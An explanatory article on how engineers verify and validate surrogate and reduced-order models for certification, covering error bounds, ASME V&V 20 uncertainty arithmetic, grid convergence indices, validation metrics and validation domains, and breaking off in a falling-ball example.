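# Validation domains and error bounds for surrogate and reduced-order models in engineering certification

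## What surrogate models are and what certification asks of them

A surrogate model is a fast calculation that stands in for a slower simulation, called the reference model. Engineers who design aircraft, reactors or heart pumps rely on simulations that solve physical equations numerically, and a single run can take hours or days. When they need thousands of runs, they run the simulation a limited number of times, fit a surrogate to the results, and use the surrogate for the rest. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the reference model on stated inputs.

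In certification, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a product meets its safety requirements. Manufacturers include computed results in their evidence, so the authority has to judge how far to trust the computation.

A surrogate can greatly reduce computing time. To estimate a failure probability by brute force, an engineer simulates randomly drawn operating conditions and counts the failures. Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, give the rule of thumb that a reasonable estimate needs at least ten failures in the sample. For a part that fails once in a million uses, that requires about ten million simulations. At an hour per simulation, this would take more than 1,100 years of computing, while a surrogate that takes a millisecond per answer would finish in under three hours.

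### From the real system to the surrogate

Three approximations separate a surrogate from the real system it describes. The first is the mathematical model, a set of equations that simplifies the system, for example by treating a metal bracket as perfectly elastic. These equations rarely have an exact solution that can be written down, so a computer solves them approximately, on a mesh of finite cells and in finite time steps. The surrogate then approximates this computed solution.

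Take one output, at one set of inputs, and write $y_{\text{real}}$, $y_{\text{math}}$, $y_{\text{comp}}$ and $y_{\text{sur}}$ for its value at the four stages. The total error is the sum of three differences:

$$y_{\text{real}}-y_{\text{sur}}=(y_{\text{real}}-y_{\text{math}})+(y_{\text{math}}-y_{\text{comp}})+(y_{\text{comp}}-y_{\text{sur}})$$

The differences may have opposite signs and partly cancel, but the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes. This is the triangle inequality, and it gives

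$$|y_{\text{real}}-y_{\text{sur}}|\le|y_{\text{real}}-y_{\text{math}}|+|y_{\text{math}}-y_{\text{comp}}|+|y_{\text{comp}}-y_{\text{sur}}|$$

Suppose the true peak stress in the bracket is 200 megapascals (MPa). The exact solution of the equations is 192 MPa, an error of 4% of the true value. The reference model's computed solution is 190 MPa, which adds 1%, and the surrogate's prediction is 186 MPa, which adds another 2%. All three errors are in the same direction, so the surrogate is 14 MPa too low, a total error of 7%. If the surrogate had predicted 194 MPa instead, it would still have differed from the reference model by 2%, but its total error would have been only 3%. In practice the signs of the errors are unknown, so engineers can't assume that they will partly cancel.

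A developer who reports "2% error" for this surrogate has measured only the last link, which is the easy one to measure because it only requires running both models on the same inputs. Measuring the first link requires an experiment, and experiments have errors too. The *General introduction* to simulation from CEA, the French atomic energy commission, accordingly treats measurements as a separate level of description alongside reality, the model and the algorithm. The three figures must also refer to the same output at the same inputs. Adding an average error for one link to a worst-case error for another does not give a bound on the total error.

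### The vocabulary of evidence

Engineering bodies have long defined the checks on this chain in slightly different words. *Overview of Verification* (Stewart, 2009) lists three official definitions of verification, from an aerospace institute, the US Defense Department and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME has since issued a standard for the terms, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (VVUQ 1-2022). ASME's teaching slides, *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), explain the main ideas and warn that systems engineers use "verification" and "validation" to mean something else.

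Verification checks the mathematics, and ASME divides it into two parts. Code verification tests whether the program implements the equations correctly, usually by running it on a problem with a known solution. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular output for the intended application, where no known solution exists.

Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real system for its intended use, by comparing its results with observations. The intended use determines which observations are relevant. In ASME's example, planners should test a city traffic model against rush-hour data, not data from a quiet Sunday morning.

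*Astrophysical Validation* (2018) defines calibration as adjusting a model's parameters so that its results agree better with experimental data. Calibration is easy to confuse with validation because both compare a model's results with measurements. But a good match to the data used for calibration results partly from the calibration itself, so validation needs other data.

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how much the answer could vary, given the imprecision in the inputs, the model and the measurements. An engineer describes the uncertain inputs as ranges or probability distributions, runs the model on many samples from them, and looks at the spread of the results.

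A quantity of interest is the output on which the decision depends, such as a peak stress or a braking distance. The context of use is the question the model helps to answer, together with the role its output plays in the answer. Suppose the question is whether the bracket survives every landing load. An engineer might use a surrogate to screen 5,000 load cases and then run the reference model on the worst 50, or might submit the surrogate's results as the final proof. The surrogate and the quantity of interest are the same in both uses, but the second requires far stronger evidence, because in the first the surrogate only has to avoid dropping a dangerous case from the list.

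ASME's worked example of April 2026 applies most of these terms to a ball launched at 50 metres per second. The quantity of interest is the distance the ball travels. Solution verification estimates the numerical error at about 2.8 m. Ten thousand runs with varied air density, drag, speed and launch angle give a mean distance of 86.6 m and a standard deviation of 5.9 m. Ten measured launches average 80.3 m, so the model overshoots by about 6.4 m. The model fails because the prediction must be accurate to within 7 m and the combined figure is about 13 m (the next section explains how such figures combine). The example recommends determining the drag coefficient more precisely first, because it causes most of the spread.

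ASME lists a surrogate's own error among the numerical errors, next to the errors of solving the equations. A surrogate that matches its reference model perfectly has therefore passed a numerical check, but it also reproduces any errors in how the reference model represents the real world.

### Four kinds of surrogate

Fields use the terms "surrogate" and "reduced-order model" differently. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* applies "reduced model" to any model that replaces a more computationally demanding one. *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (Giacomini and Díez, 2026) makes a more useful distinction by treating "surrogate" as the general term and reserving "reduced-order model" for surrogates that still solve the governing equations, but in a much smaller space of candidate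 solutions.

**Polynomial fits**, also known as response surfaces, express the output as a polynomial in the input parameters. Exactly one polynomial of degree $n-1$ or less passes through the results of $n$ runs at different values of a single parameter. Engineers can instead choose a lower degree and minimise the sum of the squared errors, so that the curve passes near the points but not necessarily through them. Sampling on a grid becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. With ten values per parameter, two parameters take a hundred runs and six take a million. Giacomini and Díez also describe the minimax criterion, an alternative to least squares that minimises the largest error anywhere in the range. It is harder to compute because it leads to nonlinear equations, while least squares needs only linear ones. The choice matters for certification because least squares controls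 the average error and can leave a large error in one corner of the range in exchange for small improvements elsewhere.

**Gaussian processes**, or kriging, treat the unknown output at each input as a random variable with a normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, typically less the further apart they lie. Each run of the reference model then updates the picture, and the result at any new input is a best estimate together with a variance:

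$$\sigma^2_{\text{posterior}}=\sigma^2_{\text{prior}}-\boldsymbol{\tau}^{\top}\boldsymbol{C}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\tau}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{C}$ holds the covariances among the inputs already sampled and $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ those between the samples and the new input. The built-in error bar is an attraction, but once the kernel is fixed, it depends only on where the samples lie, not on the outputs of the runs. If the kernel assumes a smoother response than the real one, the error bar will be too narrow. According to *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025), Gaussian processes do best with a single output, few inputs and limited data.

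**Reduced-order models built from stored solutions** approximate the whole solution, for example the stress at each of a million mesh points. The engineer runs the reference model at a number of parameter values and stores the complete results, called snapshots. Proper orthogonal decomposition then uses a matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, to extract the patterns, or modes, that account for most of the variation among the snapshots. Any new solution is approximated by the average snapshot plus a weighted sum of the leading modes, so the million unknowns might shrink to twenty weights. A reduced-order model in the strict sense finds the weights by solving the reference model's own equations within the small space spanned by these modes, which usually requires access to the simulation code. A non-intrusive version interpolates the weights from the stored runs without solving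 the equations. For the non-intrusive version, *Active-Learning-Driven Surrogate Modeling for Efficient Simulation of Parametric Nonlinear Systems* (2023) applies the triangle inequality again to split the last link of the chain into the error from interpolating the weights and the error from keeping only a few modes, and keeping more modes reduces only the second.

**Neural networks** pass the inputs through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error, often the mean squared error, over a set of runs of the reference model. A well-known theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but not that training on a given set of runs will find that network. Jakeman and colleagues note that deep networks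 can handle high-dimensional data, which is difficult for Gaussian processes, but need large datasets. Generating that much data takes a lot of computation when the reference model is slow to run.

### What the authority decides

An aviation authority considers the quality of a model only as part of deciding whether a particular design meets a particular requirement. The US rule on the strength of large airplanes is *Proof of structure*, section 25.307 of the federal aviation regulations. The manufacturer must show compliance "for each critical loading condition", and may rely on structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that type of structure. Otherwise it must test. The FAA's advisory circular *AC 25.307-1* traces the rule's basic intent to the early 1940s. Similarly, EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* requires manufacturers to validate their methods of predicting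 the forces that a structure has to withstand with measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable.

Certification concerns each load case, but developers commonly summarise a surrogate by its average error over a set of test cases, which can hide a large error in the case that matters most. For example, a surrogate for peak stress that errs by 1% in 999 load cases and by 40% in one has an average error of only 1.04%. Suppose the one case is the hardest landing, where the true stress is 500 MPa in a part allowed at most 400 MPa, and the surrogate predicts 300 MPa. The part would appear to pass with a quarter of its allowance to spare, although its true stress exceeds the limit by a quarter.

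This case is invented, but there are ordinary reasons to expect a surrogate's errors to be concentrated near critical conditions, where they do the most harm. These conditions tend to lie at the edges of the operating range, where sample runs are sparse, and they often involve abrupt changes, such as buckling, that a smooth fit smooths out. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) identifies poorly distributed samples and strong nonlinearity as causes of unreliable failure estimates.

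Li and Xiu argued that sampling a surrogate can give a badly wrong failure probability however accurate the surrogate is. In their simplest counterexample, the system is exactly at its limit for every input, which counts as safe, and the surrogate is too low by $1/N$. If $N$ is a million, the surrogate is off by only a millionth everywhere, yet it predicts certain failure when the true probability is zero. In another counterexample, the system fails for half of the inputs and is exactly at its limit for the other half. Polynomial approximations get closer to the system on average as their degree rises, but they oscillate around the limit and so classify about three quarters of the inputs as failures.

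These examples are slightly less general than they seem, because both place a large share of the inputs exactly on the boundary between safe and failed. Without such a share, the estimated failure probability converges to the correct value as the surrogate improves. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (2015) restates the result as a fundamental flaw in sampling a surrogate, which is too strong as a general claim.

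The practical difficulty remains despite the objection, because every real surrogate has finite accuracy. An inequality in Li and Xiu's proof limits how often large errors can occur. If a surrogate has a root-mean-square error $e$, its error can exceed $\gamma$ on at most a fraction $(e/\gamma)^2$ of the inputs, weighted by probability. A surrogate with a root-mean-square error of 1 MPa could therefore be wrong by 100 MPa on one input in ten thousand. For most purposes nobody would notice, but if a part may fail at most once in a million uses, one in ten thousand is a hundred times the allowed failure rate.

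Li and Xiu use the surrogate where its answer is more than $\gamma$ from the limit and run the reference model everywhere else. Setting $\gamma$ to 100 times the root-mean-square error guarantees the failure probability to within one in ten thousand. For one in a million, the factor rises to 1,000, which widens the band in which the expensive model has to run. The guarantee covers only agreement with the reference model, which may itself be wrong about the bracket.

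Researchers also build simplified models of neural networks to try to explain what the networks compute. As with engineering surrogates, a simplified model that matches its network well on average may still be wrong on the particular input a decision depends on.

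## How numerical error and model error are measured under the ASME standards

ASME started with a single guide for solid mechanics and by March 2026 listed eleven documents on the credibility of computational models. V&V 10 describes the whole process of verification and validation for solid mechanics, from developing the model to designing the experiments. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), or V&V 20, gives formulas for estimating a model's error at one test condition from a simulated value, a measured value and their uncertainties. *VVUQ 20.1* (2024), which carries the prefix ASME now uses for newer editions, extends the calculation to many comparisons at once. The other documents cover terminology, worked examples, uncertainty quantification, scaled-down nuclear experiments, medical devices (V&V 40), the life cycle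 of a model and the choice of software. A subcommittee, VVUQ 70, deals with machine learning. Neither V&V 10 nor V&V 20 gives engineers step-by-step rules. An older ASME flyer, *Verification and Validation in Computations*, explained that the field was not yet ready for them.

An engineer following V&V 20 first checks the program, then estimates the numerical error in a particular result, and then compares that result with a measurement. The order matters because a coding mistake and a bad physical assumption can cancel at the test condition and produce a good match despite both errors.

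### Checking the program against a manufactured solution

If a program contains a coding mistake, a finer mesh may only bring its results closer to a wrong answer. Code verification needs a known solution to expose such mistakes, but textbook solutions exist mostly for simple shapes and equations, so they leave much of a large program untested.

The method of manufactured solutions avoids this difficulty by starting from the answer. The engineer makes up a formula for the solution, substitutes it into the equations, and works out which heat source or load would make it exactly right. The engineer then runs the program with that source or load and checks whether the output matches the formula.

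A rod of length 1 has both ends held at temperature zero. In suitable units, its steady temperature $u(x)$ satisfies $-u''=q$, where $q(x)$ is the heat supplied at position $x$. The engineer chooses the solution $u=\sin(\pi x)$ and differentiates it twice to find the required heat supply, $q=\pi^2\sin(\pi x)$. The exact temperature at the midpoint is 1. With this heat supply, a standard finite-difference program overestimates that temperature by 0.05303 when it divides the rod into 4 intervals, 0.01295 with 8 and 0.00322 with 16.

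The errors shrink, but code verification also tests how fast they shrink. On a fine enough grid with spacing $h$, the error is roughly $Ch^p$, where $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of convergence. Theory gives the expected order for each numerical method. The observed order comes from the errors on two grids whose spacings differ by a factor $r$:

$$p_{\text{obs}}=\frac{\ln(E_{\text{coarse}}/E_{\text{fine}})}{\ln r}$$

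For the rod, the two refinements give observed orders of 2.03 and 2.01, and the expected order is 2. If the programmer had used a cruder, first-order formula at one end of the rod, each refinement would roughly halve the errors instead of quartering them. A plot of the results would still appear to converge, but the observed order would be close to 1. If the programmer had entered the conductivity 1% too high, an error of about 1% would remain however fine the grid, and the observed order would fall towards zero.

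The expected order depends on the method and the problem. *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* gives an order of 1 for a finite-element calculation with linear shell elements and 2 for a second-order flow solver if the flow contains no shock. According to the same volume, rounding errors start to grow on extremely fine grids and can eventually dominate.

A manufactured solution can be physically unrealistic, because it tests only the mathematics. But it must exercise the parts of the program that the intended application will use, so ASME asks for a test problem that uses the same terms of the equations as that application. A program that passes a test involving only heat conduction could still contain a mistake in its treatment of flowing coolant.

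### Estimating the error without a known solution

In a real application nobody has the exact solution, so the engineer has to infer the error from how the result changes as the grid gets finer. Suppose a simulation predicts that the coolant in a heat exchanger warms by 13.2, 10.8 and 10.2 °C on three successive grids, each with half the spacing of the one before.

Richardson extrapolation assumes that each result equals the zero-spacing value $f_0$ plus an error $Ch^p$. That leaves three unknowns, $f_0$, $C$ and $p$, and three results to find them from. Call the results $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, from the finest grid to the coarsest. Subtracting one result from another removes $f_0$, and dividing the two differences removes $C$:

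$$p=\frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{f_3-f_2}{f_2-f_1}\right)}{\ln r}=\frac{\ln(2.4/0.6)}{\ln 2}=2$$

The extrapolated value follows:

$$f_0\approx f_1+\frac{f_1-f_2}{r^p-1}=10.2-\frac{0.6}{3}=10.0$$

The estimated error on the finest grid is therefore 0.2 °C. The estimate could be too small, so engineers multiply it by a safety factor $F_s$. The result is the grid convergence index (GCI), which Patrick Roache proposed in *Perspective* as a uniform way of reporting refinement studies:

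$$\text{GCI}=F_s\,\frac{|f_2-f_1|}{r^p-1}=1.25\times 0.2=0.25$$

Many engineers divide the index by $f_1$ and report it as a percentage, here about 2.5%. The usual factor is 1.25 with three or more grids and 3.0 with two, because two grids aren't enough to calculate the observed order. With a doubled grid and a second-order method, the factor of 3.0 cancels the 3 in the denominator, so the index is the difference between the two results. An engineer with only the two finer coolant grids would report 0.6 °C.

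The formula works only in the asymptotic range, where the grids are fine enough for the single term $Ch^p$ to dominate the error. In this range, the index for the two coarser of three grids should equal $r^p$ times the index for the two finer ones. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a NASA-hosted tutorial by the NPARC Alliance, a US partnership for flow simulation software, applies this test to the pressure recovery of a supersonic inlet. The computed recovery is 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on three successively finer grids. The observed order is 1.79, the extrapolated value is 0.97130 and the index for the two finer grids is 0.103%. The ratio of the two quantities compared in the test is 1.002, and the tutorial concludes that the grids are well within the asymptotic range.

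That check is nearly circular, because $p$ is calculated so that the ratio of the two differences equals $r^p$. If both indices were in absolute units, the result would be exactly 1 for any three steadily converging values. The extra 0.002 appears only because the two percentages are calculated relative to slightly different pressure recoveries. Comparing the observed order with the expected one or running a fourth grid would be a real test.

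The index also depends on the safety factor. Phillips and Roy (2014), in *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics*, describe a stricter rule for second-order methods, which allows a factor of 1.25 only if the observed order is between 1.8 and 2.2 and requires 3.0 otherwise. The inlet's observed order of 1.79 is just below that range, so the rule would raise its index to about 0.25%, nearly two and a half times the reported figure.

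The index is an error estimate, and the true error can exceed it. According to Phillips and Roy, the generally accepted goal is for 95% of such estimates to be at least as large as the true error. They also point out that practical engineering problems often don't allow several grids in the asymptotic range, and that quantities at a single point, such as a local pressure, converge much more slowly than quantities for the whole flow. A good index for total drag is therefore weak evidence about the pressure at one point on the wing. Sometimes the results oscillate as the grid gets finer, and then the formula for $p$ has no solution.

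### Comparing the simulation with a measurement

V&V 20 gives an interval for the model's error, replacing the judgement engineers often make by eye when they plot simulated and measured values together. *Vvuq Metrics and Applications to Improve Your Research*, a symposium abstract about a forthcoming ASME standard on metrics, states its aim as stopping engineers from writing "The data looks similar".

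Let $S$ be the simulated value and $D$ the measured one. The comparison error is $E=S-D$, so a negative $E$ means that the simulation is below the measurement. The simulated value differs from the true value because of the model's error $\delta_{\text{model}}$, the numerical error $\delta_{\text{num}}$ and the error from imprecise inputs $\delta_{\text{input}}$. The measured value has an error $\delta_D$ of its own. The true value cancels when one subtracts:

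$$E=S-D=\delta_{\text{model}}+\delta_{\text{num}}+\delta_{\text{input}}-\delta_D$$

The engineer knows $E$ but not the individual errors. What the engineer can estimate is the standard uncertainty of the last three, meaning the standard deviation of the values each might take. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the square root of the total is the validation uncertainty:

$$u_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2+u_{\text{input}}^2+u_D^2}$$

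The model's error probably lies in the interval $E\pm u_{\text{val}}$. For a normal distribution, the probability that it does is about 68%, and ASME uses $E\pm 2u_{\text{val}}$ for 95%.

In the heat exchanger, the finest grid gives $S=10.2$ °C and the thermometers give $D=11.0$ °C, so $E=-0.8$ °C. If the convergence index of 0.25 is a 95% band, half of it, 0.125, is the standard uncertainty. Suppose that imprecise knowledge of the flow rate and other inputs contributes 0.3 and the measurement 0.4. The validation uncertainty is

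$$u_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{0.125^2+0.3^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.52$$

The model's error is therefore $-0.8\pm0.52$ °C, or about −1.3 to −0.3. Doubling the width gives an interval of about −1.8 to +0.2, which includes zero, so at 95% the data don't rule out a perfect model. Halving the index slightly understated the numerical uncertainty, since the extrapolation put the numerical error at 0.2. However, even a numerical uncertainty of 0.25 would raise $u_{\text{val}}$ only to 0.56. Using the extrapolated value of 10.0 instead of 10.2 would move the centre of the interval to −1.0.

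ASME uses the same arithmetic to get the 13 m in its example of the launched ball. It takes the root sum of squares of the numerical error, the spread from the inputs and the 2.0 m standard deviation of the measured launches, which is 6.8 m, and adds the model's overshoot of 6.4 m. ASME notes that this assumes roughly independent errors and that combining errors with uncertainties in this way is not strictly correct. Its next steps are to reduce the input contribution to below 3 m and the numerical error to below 1 m. Meeting both targets would still leave a total of about 10 m, above the 7 m requirement, unless the overshoot also shrank.

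### Why noisy data can make a poor model look acceptable

The ball example also shows how easily an uncertain comparison can be mistaken for a good one. In V&V 20's terms, the model error is $6.4\pm6.8$ m. This interval includes zero even before its width is doubled, so an engineer could report that the simulation "agrees with the data within the uncertainty". But the simulation is off by 8% on average and is rejected in the example.

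In the heat exchanger, replacing the thermometers changes the verdict while the model and the comparison error stay the same:

| Measurement uncertainty (°C) | Validation uncertainty (°C) | Model error at twice the width (°C) | Includes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | −1.48 to −0.12 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | −1.83 to +0.23 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 1.05 | −2.90 to +1.30 | Yes |

Only the best thermometers reveal the model's error, so a manufacturer that passes whenever the interval includes zero has an incentive to measure badly. Requiring the whole interval to lie within the accuracy that the decision needs removes that incentive. If the coolant temperature has to be right to within 2 °C, the first two rows pass and the third fails, so noisy data count against the model.

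Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that V&V 20 estimates the size of the error and is not a pass/fail exercise. The accuracy requirement has to come from the application. But many ways of scoring agreement do produce a pass or a fail. *A General Model Validation and Testing Tool* (2019) discusses a proposed criterion that artificially widening the distributions should not make a model more likely to pass. An earlier review found that only one of the metrics it examined met this criterion, and the 2019 paper concludes that general versions of that metric can fail it too. Its remedy is to assume that the user isn't engaging in scientific misconduct. That may deal with deliberate widening, but imprecise instruments can also widen the distributions and let a model pass when it shouldn't, even if the user is honest.

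*Relationships between ASME VV 10 & 20, AIAA CFD, and Real Space* (Romero, 2020) separates input uncertainties that belong to the model, such as a poorly known friction coefficient, from those that belong only to the experiment. The model's uncertainties remain when engineers use it elsewhere. If the resulting spread of predictions already covers the measured value, one could argue that the model is usable as it stands, provided its predictions are reported with that spread. V&V 20 instead adds the spread to the uncertainty of the model's error. An engineer who then adds the resulting interval to later predictions, which already have the same spread, counts that spread twice.

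### Comparing distributions with the area metric

V&V 20 mainly suits systems that have one true value for each test condition, so that the uncertainty reflects what engineers don't know. Other systems vary, as in the worked example in V&V 10.1, which concerns ten nominally identical hollow beams, fixed at one end and loaded along half their length. Their tips deflect by different amounts because the material and the fixing differ slightly. A good model of such beams should reproduce the spread in deflection as well as the average.

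The area metric compares the two spreads. For any value $y$, the cumulative distribution $F(y)$ is the fraction of results at or below $y$. Plotted against $y$, it climbs from 0 to 1. The metric is the area between the simulated curve and the measured one:

$$M=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left|F_S(y)-F_D(y)\right|\,dy$$

The result has the same units as the quantity being compared. If the simulation and the experiment each give a single number, the result is the absolute difference between them.

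In the beam example, the measured deflections average 15.4 mm with a standard deviation of 0.57 mm, and the simulated ones average 14.1 mm with a standard deviation of 0.65 mm. The area metric is 1.3 mm, the same as the difference between the averages. In *On the Application of the Area Metric to Validation Exercises*, Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) replaced the simulated distribution with a single value at its mean. The metric was 1.260 mm, the same as with a normal curve for the simulated spread, so a model that predicted no variation between beams would have had the same area metric.

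This happens because the two curves hardly cross. Nearly every simulated percentile lies on the same side of the measured one, so the average gap between them equals the gap between the means. Eça and colleagues conclude that the metric is unsuitable for simulations of varying systems, which goes a little far, since 1.3 mm is the correct average gap. But an engineer may need a different figure. With normal curves fitted to both sets of results, the model underestimates the deflection by about 1.1 mm for the one beam in a hundred that bends most, and by about 1.5 mm for the one that bends least. The area metric gives neither figure, and a designer worried about excessive bending needs the first.

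Their alternative metric adds the difference between the means to the area that remains after shifting the simulated curve so that the means coincide. For normal distributions, that area is about 0.8 times the difference between the standard deviations. On the beams, the new metric gives 1.33 mm for the simulated distribution and 1.63 mm for the single value, so it does penalise the missing spread.

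Neither version solves the problem of having too few tests. Romero gives the example of fitting a normal distribution to eight measurements to estimate the range that holds the central 95% of results. The estimated range covers the entire true range only about 26% of the time, and only 28% of the time with 32 measurements. The beam example has ten measurements, so its measured curve is quite uncertain, especially in the tails. Romero found no adequate demonstrated treatment of sparse data in V&V 10 or V&V 20 as of 2020.

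### Comparing many outputs at once

The V&V 20 interval and the area metric each handle one output at a time. A wing simulation produces lift, drag and pitching moment at many angles, and comparing them one by one ignores the correlations between them, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *New validation metrics for models with multiple correlated responses*. For example, if one badly calibrated instrument supplied all the measurements, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

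VVUQ 20.1 combines all the comparisons into a single number, $E_{\text{mv}}$, and divides it by a reference value that depends on the number of comparisons. According to *Validation Tools for the Assessment of Modelling Errors* (Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus, 2025), the discrepancies as a whole are within the validation uncertainty if this ratio is below 1 and exceed it if the ratio is above 1.

A common way to build such a number puts the comparison errors in a vector $\boldsymbol{E}$ and their uncertainties in a covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{V}$, whose off-diagonal entries record what the comparisons share:

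$$E_{\text{mv}}=\sqrt{\boldsymbol{E}^{\top}\boldsymbol{V}^{-1}\boldsymbol{E}}$$

For a perfect model and $n$ comparisons, this has a typical size of $\sqrt{n}$, which can serve as the reference value. Suppose the engineer tests the heat exchanger at two flow rates, and the simulation is 0.8 °C too low both times, with a validation uncertainty of 0.52 °C each time. If the uncertainties are independent, the ratio to the reference value is about 1.6. If they have a correlation of 0.9 because both tests used the same thermometers, the ratio falls to 1.1, since one calibration fault could largely explain both errors. But if the simulation is 0.8 °C too low in one test and 0.8 °C too high in the other, the same correlation raises the ratio to 4.9, because a shared fault can't push two measurements in opposite directions and the errors must come from the model.

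The calculation requires a lot of data. Eça and colleagues applied it to the lift, drag and pitching moment of a two-dimensional wing section at nine angles between −1° and 9°. They needed five grids at each angle to estimate the numerical error, and further grids at 0.2° to either side of it because the angle was uncertain by that much.

A single ratio can also hide one large failure. Take 100 independent comparisons, of which 99 are off by 0.8 standard uncertainties and one is off by 5. The ratio is 0.94, which suggests good agreement, although the one bad result would be nearly impossible if the model were right. A surrogate's average error has the same weakness. One precaution is to calculate the ratio separately for groups of related conditions. Eça, Lopes and colleagues, in *Workshop on the Assessment of a Multivariate Metric for Validation*, asked participants to do this for the smooth,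 transitional and turbulent regions of a flow over a plate. The engineer should still look at each interval from V&V 20, because the ratio doesn't show how many degrees or newtons the model is off by, and noise lowers the ratio by increasing the uncertainties.

### Adding the surrogate's error

When a surrogate replaces the simulation, the comparison error contains one more term, the difference between the surrogate and its reference model. ASME groups this difference with the numerical errors, while pyuncertainnumber's *VV&UQ framework*, written for a 2026 aerodynamics challenge, counts it as a separate source. The sum is the same either way. If the surrogate's error is independent of the others and equally likely to be positive or negative, the validation uncertainty becomes

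$$u_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2+u_{\text{input}}^2+u_D^2+u_{\text{sur}}^2}$$

A surrogate uncertainty of 0.2 °C would raise the heat exchanger's total uncertainty from 0.52 °C to only 0.55 °C. An uncertainty of 0.5 °C would raise it to 0.72 °C, and the wider interval would make it harder to show that the model is wrong, just as a poor thermometer would.

Both assumptions behind the formula often fail. A surrogate that smooths out a peak always underestimates it, and the engineer should correct this known bias instead of treating it as random scatter. If the engineer has a guaranteed error bound rather than a standard uncertainty, it is safest to extend the interval by the full bound at each end. A bound of 0.2 °C would widen $-0.8\pm1.03$ °C to $-0.8\pm1.23$ °C.

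The surrogate can also affect the other terms. To save time, engineers may fit it to runs on a coarser grid. For the heat exchanger, a surrogate fitted to runs on the middle grid reproduces that grid's value of 10.8 °C, which is 0.8 °C above the extrapolated value, whereas the finest grid's value is only 0.2 °C above it. The engineer then has to use the middle grid's index of 1.0 °C, however closely the surrogate matches its training runs. Engineers also use surrogates to run the thousands of samples used to estimate $u_{\text{input}}$. If the surrogate responds too weakly to the flow rate, that estimate will be too small.

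Comparing a surrogate directly with a measurement can hide errors that cancel, so the engineer also has to run the reference model at the test condition to detect them. Suppose the surrogate gives 10.9 °C, the reference model on its finest grid gives 10.2 °C, and the thermometers read 11.0 °C. The surrogate appears to be off by only 0.1 °C because its error of +0.7 °C relative to the reference model nearly cancels the reference model's own error of −0.8 °C. At another flow rate the two errors might have the same sign and add up to 1.5 °C.

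## Where a validated model may be used

A comparison with an experiment measures a model's error only at that experiment's conditions. Engineers usually need predictions at other conditions, so they must judge how far from the tested conditions the measured accuracy still holds. The validation domain is the range of conditions in which they have tested the model against evidence, and the application domain is the range in which they will use it.

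If the validation domain contains the whole application domain, the engineer only has to interpolate, or predict between tested conditions. If the two domains only partly overlap, some of the intended use is extrapolation, or prediction beyond the tested conditions. The engineer can then run more tests or limit the model's use to the conditions the tests cover. Sometimes the domains don't overlap at all, because nobody can test the real conditions. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) gives the example of groundwater contamination over hundreds or thousands of years.

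Jakeman and colleagues ask developers to specify two further domains. The verification domain covers the conditions under which they have checked the numerical solution, since a grid that resolves a slow flow well may be too coarse for a fast one. The calibration domain covers the data used to adjust the model's parameters. Specifying all four domains is the second of sixteen recommendations and is part of defining the problem, along with stating the model's purpose, choosing the quantities of interest and documenting the model's structure. The recommendations on testing come later and include validating the model against requirements specific to its purpose and quantifying the uncertainty of its predictions. The order matters because a developer who chooses the application domain after testing can draw it around the conditions where the model did well.

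### Drawing the boundary

Suppose engineers test a bracket at three combinations of load and temperature: 10 kilonewtons (kN) at 20 °C, 50 kN at 20 °C, and 10 kN at 100 °C. The simplest way to set the boundary of the validation domain is to use the tested range of each parameter, here 10 to 50 kN and 20 to 100 °C. These ranges include the untested combination of 50 kN at 100 °C, which is probably the most dangerous.

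The convex hull is a stricter boundary. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the tested points. In any number of dimensions, a condition $\boldsymbol{x}$ lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the tested conditions $\boldsymbol{x}_i$, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

$$\boldsymbol{x}=\sum_i w_i\boldsymbol{x}_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

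The hull of the bracket's three tests is a triangle that excludes the corner where load and temperature are both high. It still includes 30 kN at 60 °C, which is far from all three tests.

Engineers can also measure the distance from a new condition to the nearest test, once they put kilonewtons and degrees on a common scale. If they divide each parameter by its range, 30 kN at 60 °C is 0.71 from the nearest test. A load of 10 kN at 105 °C is only 0.06 away, although it lies outside both the rectangle and the triangle. Engineers can't tell from geometry alone which prediction is riskier, because that depends on how the bracket behaves. A better scale gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect the quantity of interest. Engineers can identify these by sensitivity analysis, which involves varying the model's inputs and recording how much the output changes, but this can't reveal the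 effect of parameters the model leaves out.

### Three balls and a softball

An example in the National Research Council's report shows how much depends on the choice of boundary. The task is to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 m, using timed drops of other balls from a 60 m tower. There are twelve drops: six of a bowling ball, at 10 m intervals from 10 to 60 m, and three each of a basketball and a baseball, from 20, 40 and 60 m. The timing errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. None of the drops used a softball or started above 60 m.

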